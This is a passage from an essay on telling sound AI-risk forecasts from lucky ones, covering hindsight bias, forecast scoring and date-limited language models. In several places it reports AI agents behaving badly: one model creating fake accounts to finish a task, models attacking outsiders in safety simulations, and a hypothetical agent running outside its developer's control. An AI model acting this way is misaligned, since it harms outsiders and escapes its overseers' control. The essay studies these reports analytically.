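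Hanson's position in 2008 was somewhat like the farmer's. He took the prospect of human-level machines seriously because he expected people to emulate a human brain. Very capable machines have since arrived, but through deep learning. If deep learning had failed, Hanson would have held the same belief for the same reason, and no such machines would exist yet.

Yudkowsky is harder to classify, because he was wrong about some of the details and it is unclear how much they mattered. Two cases in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck* help to separate errors that matter from errors that don't. In one, John remembers locking his front door in the morning and later believes that it is locked. It is, but only because his wife came home, unlocked it and, unusually for her, locked it again when she left. In the other, from the philosopher Peter Klein, a teacher believes that he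 has an appointment on Monday because he thinks his secretary told him so on Friday, when the secretary actually told him on Thursday. Klein thinks that the teacher still knows about the appointment, because his false belief about when he was told is close enough to the truth.

Yudkowsky was roughly right that general methods would produce intelligence, which supports the claim that people could build powerful AI whatever hardware it takes. To that extent, his mistake about computing power is like the teacher's mistake about the day. But a reader who believed in powerful AI because a small team could build it cheaply was in John's position. If chips had stopped improving in 2005, today's AI would not exist, but that reader's reasons would have looked just as good.

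Hindsight bias makes it harder to recognise when a correct belief was lucky. To decide whether a belief could easily have been wrong, people have to imagine how events might have gone differently, with slower chips, for example, or with neural networks that stopped improving in 2014. Those who feel that AI's success was inevitable will find these alternatives far-fetched, so they will tend to mistake luck for good judgment.

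### Why most successful outsiders may have been guessing

We can estimate how often success comes from luck even without knowing a forecaster's reasons. Suppose 200 people each make one bold forecast. Ten have a method that succeeds 20 percent of the time, and the other 190 are guessing and succeed 2 percent of the time.

| | Have a method | Are guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 10 | 190 |
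| Chance of success | 20% | 2% |
| Expected successes | 2 | 3.8 |

About 5.8 people should succeed, and 2 of them should have a method. A success therefore raises the chance that a forecaster had the method from 5 percent to about 34 percent (2 divided by 5.8), but about two-thirds of the successful forecasters were still guessing.

By the same numbers, a successful forecaster's next bold prediction has about an 8 percent chance of coming true, because there is a 34 percent chance that the forecaster has a method that works a fifth of the time and a 66 percent chance that the forecaster is guessing. For someone picked at random from the original 200, the chance is about 3 percent. It would make sense to listen to the successful forecaster much more carefully than before, but still expect the next prediction to fail. This is close to how Matthews now treats forecasts of 30 percent growth.

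The result depends heavily on how often guessers succeed. If they succeed 10 percent of the time instead of 2 percent, a success raises the chance that the forecaster had a method only from 5 percent to about 10 percent. Anyone who predicted in 2008 that AI would become smarter than humans disagreed with most experts, but the evidence could support a probability as high as 60 percent, so the prediction was more likely to succeed than it may now seem.

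Repeated success is much better evidence if the successes are independent. A second one would raise the chance that the forecaster has a method from 34 to 84 percent. Bregman says that his second group has been right "again and again", but he also says that they made "one spectacularly successful bet", that the graph of AI progress would keep rising. If it does, forecasts about mathematics, programming and the number of chatbot users may all come true together, and they would then be much weaker evidence than the same number of successes on unrelated subjects. Zitron's 25 failures probably have a common cause as well.

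This successful bet also differs from what many early authors argued. Kurzweil and Moravec did extrapolate trends, but Yudkowsky rejected this as a way to predict when AI would arrive. The accuracy of people who extrapolated trends in the 2010s is therefore weak evidence that Yudkowsky's reasoning in the 2000s was good.

Selection also affects whom people remember. Matthews recalls talking at the 2015 conference to Chris Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic, and to Amanda Askell and Buck Shlegeris, who also became prominent in AI. He says he doesn't remember everyone he met. Someone there may have been just as sure of an idea that came to nothing, and that person would be much less likely to appear in his essay.

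### What happened to economists who called the extremes

Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang, who study business and management, found a stronger version of this effect among professional economists. In *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010), they used a formal model, two laboratory experiments, and three years of quarterly *Wall Street Journal* forecasts of interest rates and inflation to argue that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgment.

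*“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (Denrell, 2013) reports that the economist who correctly predicted the most extreme events, with six, was the least accurate overall. That economist's forecasts were off by 41.5 percent on average, compared with 17.4 percent for the other economists. Another economist, Sung Won Sohn, had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55 in two consecutive periods. In the next, he correctly predicted high inflation when most of his colleagues expected it to be low. He had visited a California jeans maker who couldn't keep up with demand for $250 jeans, and concluded that people must have money to spend.

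The likely explanation is that economists who often depart from the average forecast catch more of the unusual outcomes but miss by more when nothing unusual happens. The finance blog Daily Speculations objects that this makes the result partly automatic. It says Denrell and Fang counted a forecast or outcome as extreme if it was more than 20 percent above or below the average prediction, and found a correlation of 0.53 between calling extremes and average error. The blog also complains, fairly, that three years of data, from mid-2002 to mid-2005, is very little. The first objection explains the finding but doesn't refute it, since people do admire forecasters for the extremes they caught and tend to overlook the misses that came with them.

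*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) used a simulation to show that this way of judging can favour a forecaster who is deliberately wrong. The simulation generated 10,000 values of a quantity that varies around zero. One forecaster used all the available information correctly. An "extremist" had the same information but added 2.5 to every forecast.

| Average error | Best possible forecaster | Extremist |
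|---|---|---|
| All cases | 0.64 | 2.51 |
| Highest 5 percent of outcomes | 1.35 | 1.16 |

The extremist was about four times as inaccurate overall, but did better on the cases that would have made the news. Lerch and colleagues conclude that if people check forecasts only after a catastrophe, forecasters benefit from always predicting catastrophe. They recommend grouping forecasts by what the forecaster predicted instead of by what happened. For the early AI authors, that would mean collecting all the technologies they expected to transform or endanger the world and counting how many did, since looking only at AI means choosing the subject because of how it turned out.

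These findings only partly apply to a single claim about a whole century. The economists forecast the same quantities every quarter, so each built up a track record, and inflation usually stays near what most economists expect. The AI experts had no comparable record of success and disagreed about whether human-level AI would ever exist. Departing from their average view was therefore less of a warning sign than departing from the average forecast of next quarter's inflation.

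The kind of prediction also matters. Denrell and Fang studied people who named a figure far from everyone else's. Yudkowsky made a similar prediction in 2001, when he expected transhuman AI between 2005 and 2020. Bostrom wrote only that the chance of superintelligence within some people's lifetimes was not negligible, and Denrell and Fang's results give no reason to distrust a statement like that.

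If even a few forecasters have a method, a successful bold prediction is some evidence of competence, as the example of the 200 people shows. Denrell therefore overstates his case when he says that such successes don't signal competence "at all". His comparison of forecasting with sprinting is more convincing. Nobody wins an Olympic 100 metres by luck, because a slow runner never qualifies, but in fields where chance plays a large part, unskilled people regularly win. Long-range forecasting about technology seems closer to those fields than to sprinting.

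### Nanotechnology

Nanotechnology is the best comparison for the AI forecasts, because many of the same people made similar arguments about it. They meant the machines that the engineer Eric Drexler described in the 1980s, which would build things atom by atom and copy themselves. In 1999 Yudkowsky expected this technology by 2010 and thought human extinction would be the default result. Bostrom's 2002 list ranked the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology above badly programmed superintelligence, and the guests at the 2008 Oxford conference gave the two technologies equal chances of causing extinction. Nobody had built such machines by 2010, and nobody has since.

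The reasoning was similar too. Living cells contain molecular machinery, so such machinery is evidently possible, just as human brains show that matter can be intelligent. Machines that copied themselves would multiply rapidly, much as an AI that improved itself would rapidly become more capable. In both cases, one small group might suddenly create the danger before anyone else had a working example to study. A reader in 2000 who found this kind of argument convincing had reason to worry about both technologies.

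The failure should count more against the early authors the more reliable they claimed to be. In the example of the 200 people, suppose a successful forecaster also made one bold forecast that failed. The chance that this person has the method falls only from 34 to 30 percent, because even the method fails four times in five. A failure like nanotechnology should therefore only slightly lower our trust in an author who says "here are some things that might happen". Now suppose the method is supposed to be right 80 percent of the time. A failure is then about five times as likely from someone guessing as from someone with the method, so it should lower our trust much more. Yudkowsky's youth is a reason to give his failed forecast less weight, but his later near-certainty about extinction requires a very reliable method.

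Defenders of the AI argument can reply that it had support the nanotechnology argument lacked. Computers were getting faster at a rate anyone could check, and AI researchers had already built programs that people used. This reply is a good defense of Moravec and Kurzweil, whose forecasts relied on hardware, but a weaker one of Yudkowsky, who gave hardware trends little weight.

They can also reply that the case for AI risk didn't depend on a date. That is true of the arguments about an AI's goals, and even the claim about building smarter-than-human AI allowed the whole century. But the claim that people could build Drexler's machines this century hasn't been refuted either. It is fairer to compare two dated forecasts by the same author, nanotechnology by 2010 and transhuman AI by 2020, both of which failed. The nanotechnology case is therefore a strong reason to distrust this circle's dates,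 and a weaker reason to distrust its opinions about what is possible.

Matthews is aware of the problem and mentions the bad record of the Extropians, a 1990s group of technological optimists whose mailing list Bostrom, Hanson and Yudkowsky all used. He still thinks speculation is an unreliable guide to the future, but says it worked "shockingly well in this case". Lerch and colleagues would object that he chose this case after seeing the result.

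### Forecasts made in advance and arguments refitted afterwards

An argument can also survive because its defenders adjust it as events unfold. In *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (2004), Hitchcock and Sober examine why predicting a fact seems to support a theory more than accommodating it (using the fact to build the theory).

Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober explain the value of successful prediction by the risk of overfitting, which means fitting a theory to accidents in the data. Suppose you plot a company's sales for ten years. A curve with ten adjustable numbers can pass exactly through all ten points, including bumps that were accidents. A straight line has only two adjustable numbers and misses most of the points slightly, but it will usually predict the eleventh year's sales better. When a theory correctly predicts a fact its author did not use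 to build it, this is evidence that the author didn't overfit. Hitchcock and Sober suggest that accommodation, or fitting a theory to known facts, is a fault only if the theorist doesn't guard against overfitting. A theory revised after the event can therefore still be a good one, but the facts used to revise it can't also serve as an independent test of it.

Readers need to know which facts an author already knew when making a prediction. *State of the field*, a review of the debate about novel prediction, describes a scientist who pretends to have predicted data she had already gathered. It quotes the view that lying about this would be as dishonest as making up experimental results. An author who honestly misremembers an old prediction will mislead readers in much the same way.

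Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario does well by this standard because he published specific claims about 2026 while the outcome was still unknown. The arguments of the 2000s are harder to assess. Defenders who say the danger comes from any kind of superintelligence can fairly count anything the old texts said about all advanced AI as an advance prediction. But they can't also count the peculiarities of trained networks, such as their opacity, as successes of the old argument, because these belong to a newer argument that needs its own tests.

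An argument about every kind of AI also has to rule out some outcomes. Omohundro limited his prediction to "sufficiently advanced" systems and added the condition "unless explicitly counteracted". If an agent grabs resources, his defenders can say he was right, and if it doesn't, they can say it wasn't advanced enough or its developers had counteracted the tendency. Like the extra adjustable numbers in the sales curve, these two conditions can make the prediction fit either result. A defender could prevent that by specifying them before a test, for example by predicting that models above a stated level of ability will create unauthorised accounts in at least a fifth of runs if they have had no special training against doing so. A much lower rate would then count against the argument.

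### Four tests of an old forecast

A judge who wants to separate good judgment from luck can ask four questions:

1. Did the stated reasons match what happened?
2. Did the method work on other questions?
3. Did the author's confidence fit the evidence of the time?
4. Did rivals with the same evidence do worse?

Authors gave different reasons for claiming that people could build smarter-than-human AI this century, and some of those reasons match later events better than others. Moravec's match best, since AI did improve once computers became powerful enough. Yudkowsky was right about general methods but wrong about hardware. Bostrom's argument that nobody had good grounds to dismiss the possibility was sound, but it didn't cover how anyone would build such a machine, so there is little to compare with what happened.

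The methods behind this claim have a mixed record elsewhere. Moore's Law had held for decades by 2008, so extending hardware trends had predicted hardware well. But predicting what people will soon build from what physics allows failed for nanotechnology. Bostrom's cautious wording fitted the evidence, while Yudkowsky's range of dates was too early and too narrow, even for a guess.

Other forecasters clearly did worse on this claim. Aaronson expected human-level AI to take centuries or millennia, and many respondents in the 2006 poll thought it would never come. They had access to the same papers as Moravec and Bostrom.

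More recent forecasts show the same pattern with exact figures. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters and experts in the relevant fields forecast AI's results on four benchmarks. The table, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, shows the probability each group gave to each actual result.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| First benchmark | 21.4% | 9.3% |
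| Second benchmark | 25% | 7.2% |
| Third benchmark | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If the four results were independent, they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four reflect the same fast period of AI progress, so the true ratio is probably closer to that from a single result, which is 2 or 4 to 1. Even the experts gave each outcome less than a 50% chance. Forecasters in the same tournament expected too much progress in climate technology, so general optimism about technology would not have been a reliable basis for forecasts.

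The early authors may also have helped make this claim come true. Lerch and colleagues mention an older problem in marketing, where a forecast can affect the outcome it predicts by influencing which products companies develop. If Yudkowsky's warnings helped bring about DeepMind and OpenAI, as Aaronson thinks, he deserves more credit for influence and somewhat less for foresight.

Instrumental convergence does well on the first question. Omohundro predicted that AI systems would seek resources because resources help with almost any goal, and in 2026 Mythos 5 created fake accounts because they would help it finish an ordinary task. The match is weaker for self-protection and for guarding goals, since models that do these things may be imitating their training text. Some of that text derives from Omohundro's argument, so this part of his forecast could be partly self-fulfilling.

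Omohundro's method was to work out what a system would do if it pursued its goals efficiently. The method works fairly well for companies and animals, which also compete for resources, but he knew about those cases when he wrote, so they don't test his foresight. His confidence is hard to grade because he gave no probabilities. The rate of attacks in the AI Security Institute's simulations varied widely between models. That fits a tendency that training can suppress, and it is evidence against the stronger claim that every capable system would behave this way.

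Hardly any rival forecasts exist to compare with Omohundro's. The AAAI panel doubted that people would lose control of intelligent systems, but it published no forecast of how capable agents would behave when an obstacle blocked their goal. If someone had predicted in 2008 that such agents would stop and ask for permission, we could now compare that prediction's record with his. The record would be mixed, because Mythos 5 often attacked and Opus 5.5 never did.

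## Ways to judge an old argument without using the ending

Judging whether an old argument was good or merely lucky requires some idea of how it looked before anyone knew the outcome. Fischhoff found that asking people to ignore the outcome barely helps, so psychologists, legal scholars and computer scientists have tried other ways to recover that earlier view. People judging the claim that AI catastrophe is likely have another option, which is to write down what they think now, before anyone knows the outcome.

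### Considering the opposite

The best-tested method is to explain how things could have turned out differently. Roese and Vohs describe a 1988 experiment in which physicians read a patient's symptoms and then learned which of several diagnoses, such as alcohol withdrawal or Alzheimer's disease, was correct. Physicians who had to give a reason each diagnosis might have been correct showed less hindsight bias than those who did not, but still showed some. Roese and Vohs think this works because people usually stop at the first good explanation of an event, and looking for others reminds them how many outcomes were possible.

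Asking for too many alternatives can make the bias worse. In *When Debiasing Backfires*, Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002) gave students Fischhoff's passage about the Gurkha war, told most of them who had won, and asked some to list ways the other side could have won. The table shows the results of their second experiment, with 79 students.

| Group | Average probability given to the outcome |
|---|---|
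| Not told who won | 48% |
| Told, listed no alternatives | 58% |
| Told, asked for 2 alternatives | 54% |
| Told, asked for 10 alternatives | 68% |

Students asked for ten alternatives came up with fewer than nine on average and found the task hard. Sanna and colleagues infer that the students took the difficulty as a sign that the war could hardly have ended differently. In a later pair of studies, *Debiasing the hindsight bias*, people listed 4 or 12 ways a football game or the 2000 US presidential election could have gone the other way. Listing 12 increased the bias, except among people who attributed the difficulty to their own lack of knowledge.

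Roese and Vohs therefore recommend listing no more than two or three alternatives. But the evidence that listing two helps is weaker than the evidence that listing ten does harm. The 54 percent in the table doesn't differ significantly from 48 or 58 percent, so listing two alternatives may have reduced the bias or had no effect.

A judge of the early AI risk arguments could write an alternative history in which neural networks stalled after 2009. In it, chips stop getting cheaper, the AlexNet team can't train a large enough network, and neural networks remain a way of reading handwritten digits. The judge could then reread the texts of the 2000s as someone living in that version of 2026 would.

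Some passages read very differently in the imagined history. Good's remark about artificial neural circuitry becomes a quaint detail, and Moravec's hardware forecasts become more failed predictions. Aaronson's "centuries or millennia" sounds wise, although the objections that readers raised in 2008 are just as good. Other passages hardly change. Bostrom was still right that nobody had good grounds for calling the probability of superintelligence negligible, and Omohundro's reasoning is as strong or weak as before, since he didn't say when anyone would build an advanced system. Yudkowsky's forecast of transhuman AI by 2020 fails in both histories, but people are more inclined to forgive it in the real one.

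If the judge's opinion of a passage changes with the history she imagines, it rests partly on the outcome. Hedden would call some of that influence legitimate, so imagining different histories can show which opinions to re-examine, but not how far to revise them.

The choice of alternative history also matters. According to Roese and Vohs, imagining a different outcome can increase hindsight bias if it draws attention to one satisfying cause. Someone who thinks "she would have won the match if she had trained harder" may decide that she was bound to lose. Similarly, a judge who imagines only a world without cheap chips may conclude that cheap chips made today's AI inevitable. Writing a second history would help, one in which chips keep improving but making networks larger stops improving them.

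### Hiding the outcome from the judge

In many countries, courts may judge a defendant only on what he could reasonably have known at the time. But jurors in a negligence trial know that the accident happened, and experiments have found that this knowledge affects their verdicts. According to Hedden, legal scholars have therefore proposed keeping the outcome from jurors as far as possible, or letting judges or experts decide instead. The second proposal assumes that experts are less prone to hindsight bias, which is uncertain.

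Hiding the outcome is difficult even in court, because people rarely sue a railroad unless something went wrong, so the lawsuit itself suggests that there was an accident. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example of a forecasting question that reveals its own answer. Suppose that in 2025 someone tests a forecaster with an old question, whether Queen Elizabeth will live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the tester can already have the answer only if she died before then. The forecaster can therefore work out that the answer is no without knowing anything about her health.

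Hedden objects that a blinded judge loses real evidence. If the outcome helps people assess how strong the earlier evidence was, blinding jurors may be "a step in the wrong direction". This is a good objection to relying only on a blinded verdict, but a judge can first estimate the strength of the evidence without knowing the outcome and then revise it after learning the outcome. Hedden's own argument needs a starting estimate of this kind.

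Almost no one could now make the first estimate for the early AI risk arguments. The person would have to understand Omohundro's paper without knowing that machines can now hold a conversation and write software. Removing names and dates from the texts wouldn't help, because the subject would still be obvious. Mixing the texts with old essays about nanotechnology and space travel wouldn't help either, because readers also know how those technologies have turned out.

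Blinding is more practical for narrower claims. Many people who use chatbots have never heard of the UK AI Security Institute's experiments. A researcher could give them Omohundro's paper and the best objections to it, ask how often a capable agent would attack an outsider to finish a task, and only then show them the results. These readers would still know that capable agents exist, so their answers would help assess the argument for instrumental convergence but not the claim that people could build such agents.

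### Language models that know only old text

Educated people can't avoid knowing about recent events, but a language model trained only on text from before 2009 should have no information about what happened afterwards.

Telling a current model to pretend that it is 2008 doesn't stop it from using what it learned about later events. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on questions from a forecasting site and told them to use only what people knew before January 2023. The models did better on questions whose answers were probably in their training data than on questions about events too recent to be in it, and the instruction removed only 48 percent of this advantage. Their written reasoning almost never mentioned events after January 2023, so reading it would rarely have revealed the problem. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) notes that models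 can't reliably judge which parts of their own knowledge come from after a given date.

Researchers therefore have to train a model on old text from the start. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) describes the most relevant series. A finance group at Washington University in St. Louis built it to test whether a model could predict share prices from the news without having read what happened next. The group trained a first model on 7 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages, news archives and scientific papers published before 2000. They then continued its training with text from 2000, saved a copy, and repeated this for each year until 2024. A researcher can now choose the copy whose training ended in 2007 or 2008. *SciTBERT* (2026) describes a stricter procedure, which trains a new model from scratch for each year on papers, patents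 and web text. Its models fill in missing words and can't hold a conversation.

The finance group checked for leaks by asking the models to name US presidents. No model correctly named a president first elected after its training ended. The group repeated the test on instruction-following versions (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025, *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*) and again found no correct answers about later elections. But those versions also got 16 of 83 answers wrong about presidents elected before their cutoffs. The 2015 version, for example, didn't name Obama as the winner in 2008. This weakens the evidence that nothing leaked, because a model that gets a later election wrong might have seen the answer and failed to learn it.

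These models are also too weak to assess a difficult argument. In automated comparisons between the instruction-following versions and a small chatbot from 2024, the 1999 version's answers won only 13 percent of the time, and the 2024 version's won 17 percent. The first ChatGPT-like models in the series could take in only 1,792 tokens at once, much less than the length of Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter.

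More capable historical models exist, but their training data ends much too early. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes Talkie, a model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text with a cutoff at the end of 1930. The developers chose that date because older text is out of copyright in the United States. A similar model for 2008 would need a huge amount of text that is still under copyright. The Decoder reports that Talkie's output treats a second world war as doubtful and describes 2026 as a world of steamships, railways and penny novels.

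*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compared Talkie with modern models on 866 questions drawn mostly from texts published between 1831 and 1930. Talkie did best on the measure of how much probability each model gave to the real historical answer. When the models had to write a passage suited to a particular time and author, Talkie scored 33 out of 100 and the best modern model scored 72, on a scale where real passages average 90. Underwood and colleagues suggest that the first convincing historical chatbots may be modern models that reason carefully about the past. Such a chatbot could work for history students, but it wouldn't help to judge the early AI risk arguments. A modern model might perfectly imitate a sceptical computer scientist in 2008 and still overrate the arguments because its training data included information about 2026.

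### How later text leaks in

Even a model with a strict cutoff can contain facts about later events. Talkie can give some details about the Second World War and the founding of the United Nations, although its builders used software to remove documents that seemed to date from after 1930. Old books often contain modern introductions and footnotes, and some files have the wrong date. Talkie's answers have also cast doubt on the prospect of a second world war, so a model can contain leaked facts without using them in every answer. A few naive predictions therefore don't prove that a model has none.

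Paleka and colleagues found similar problems on the web. Publishers change pages without changing the date, and pages carry comments and sidebars from later years. Many early AI risk arguments appeared on blogs, where readers could add comments years later. Search engines also rank old pages using present knowledge. When they searched for "wuhan" and allowed only results from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only during the COVID-19 pandemic. Someone collecting AI texts from 2006 in this way would probably find too much about deep belief networks.

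Efforts to keep out later knowledge can also introduce hindsight. The finance group used example conversations to train its models to follow instructions, and asked GPT-4.1 to remove any that contained knowledge from after 1999. GPT-4.1 also had to remove conversations about subjects that "only gained significant economic, cultural, scientific, or technological relevance after 1999", even if the subjects were older. The danger of superintelligent AI is such a subject. A conversation about Good's 1965 paper could have taken place in 1999, but this filter might well remove it because the subject became prominent later. The original training text doesn't pass through this filter, so it might still have included the idea.

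No one appears to have published an experiment that gives the early AI risk texts to a date-limited model, though one would be possible, at least with short extracts. A researcher could ask the 2007 model whether people will build smarter-than-human AI this century and compare the probabilities it gives to "yes" and "no". The researcher would then add an argument by Bostrom or Omohundro, ask again, and see how far the probabilities moved. An equally long argument for nanotechnology would show whether the model simply agrees with whatever it has just read.

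Comparisons like these are essential because a high score doesn't prove that a model has memorized the outcome. In *Reading or Remembering?*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) gave models only a date and asked whether the US economy had grown quickly or slowly in that quarter. A model that guesses at random should rank a fast-growth quarter above a slow-growth one half the time. Models that mostly couldn't have learned the answers in training scored up to 64 percent, because their general expectations about different periods happened to fit the results. Similarly, a 2007 model that gave AI risk a high probability might only be reflecting the excited tone of technology magazines.

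Even a perfectly clean model would be of limited use. It would show which answers were likely in the writing of the time, including jokes and fashionable dismissals, but the warranted credence depends on how good the reasons were. It would also miss doubts that people never published. A more capable model might weigh reasons instead of imitating opinions, but researchers should first test it on old arguments whose outcomes are known. For instance, they could give Talkie arguments from the 1920s for and against atomic energy, rocket travel and several technologies that failed, and check whether it rates the arguments that proved right as stronger.

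### Recording the criteria before the outcome

People can record now what would count for and against the claim that catastrophe is likely, though it is too late to record what a careful reader thought in 2008. Later judges would then have to guess less, and forecasters would be less likely to misremember what they expected. It helps to write down the reasons for a forecast as well as the probability. Roese and Vohs report that people who think a question through more thoroughly recall their original answer better and show less hindsight bias.

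The usual way to grade a probability is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome:

(p − y)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. The score can be used to compare Shlegeris's 20 percent forecast of an AI disaster within a year with someone else's 1 percent.

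| | Forecast of 20% | Forecast of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Event doesn't happen | 0.04 | 0.0001 |
| Event happens | 0.64 | 0.98 |

Suppose the true chance of an event is 20 percent. Over many such forecasts, a person who says 20 percent will average a Brier score of 0.16 and a person who says 1 percent will average about 0.20, where lower is better. On any single forecast, however, the person who says 1 percent has a four in five chance of getting the better score.

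A forecast can't be scored until its outcome is known. If someone in 2008 gave a 30 percent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, their Brier score will be 0.49 if it happens and 0.09 if it doesn't. A grader who assumes an outcome today is only comparing the forecast with their own opinion. For extinction, the best recorded score would always go to people who had said zero, because nobody would be left to record an extinction.

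Collecting only forecasts that have already been settled creates the opposite problem for disasters that people would survive. Paleka and colleagues imagine a visitor from 2035 who asks whether people will find alien life before 2040. If the visitor already knows the answer, it must be yes, because a no couldn't be confirmed until 2040. Likewise, if someone in 2040 collects settled forecasts about whether AI will kill a billion people by 2100, the list will include only those that came true. Paleka and colleagues therefore recommend using only questions for which every possible answer can be checked by the grading date.

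Useful questions about catastrophe would therefore be about events that come before it and that people can check within a few years. This table uses invented events and numbers to show what such a record might look like. One person estimates how likely each event is by the end of 2030 if building smarter-than-human AI would probably lead to catastrophe, and how likely it is if catastrophe is improbable.

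| Event by the end of 2030 | If catastrophe is likely | If catastrophe is unlikely | Event happens | Event doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI agent runs outside its developer's control for 30 days | 60% | 20% | 3 to 1 for | 2 to 1 against |
| Monitoring of ordinary use finds no attacks on outsiders by any leading model for two years | 20% | 50% | 2.5 to 1 against | 1.6 to 1 for |

If this person now gives the claim a 10 percent chance of being right, the first event would raise that to 25 percent. If the event didn't happen, the chance would fall to about 5 percent. Somebody else might fill in the table differently. Anyone who gives an event the same probability in both columns agrees in advance that it is no evidence either way, so they couldn't later present it as a vindication.

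The forecast's wording needs as much care as its numbers. The record would have to specify what counts as running outside a developer's control, who decides, and how to treat the forecast if a war or treaty stops AI development. Otherwise, judges in 2030 would have to settle those questions after seeing the result.

Both events could also have the same cause, such as one company's careless training, so a judge shouldn't multiply the two ratios together as if the events were independent. Forecasters can exploit connections like this. Paleka and colleagues describe someone in 2023 who has to answer many questions about American politics in 2025. If he assumes one party will win the presidency and bases every answer on that, he has about an even chance of beating more careful forecasters. Someone who answered every question about AI as if disaster were certain, or impossible, could rank first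 in the same way.
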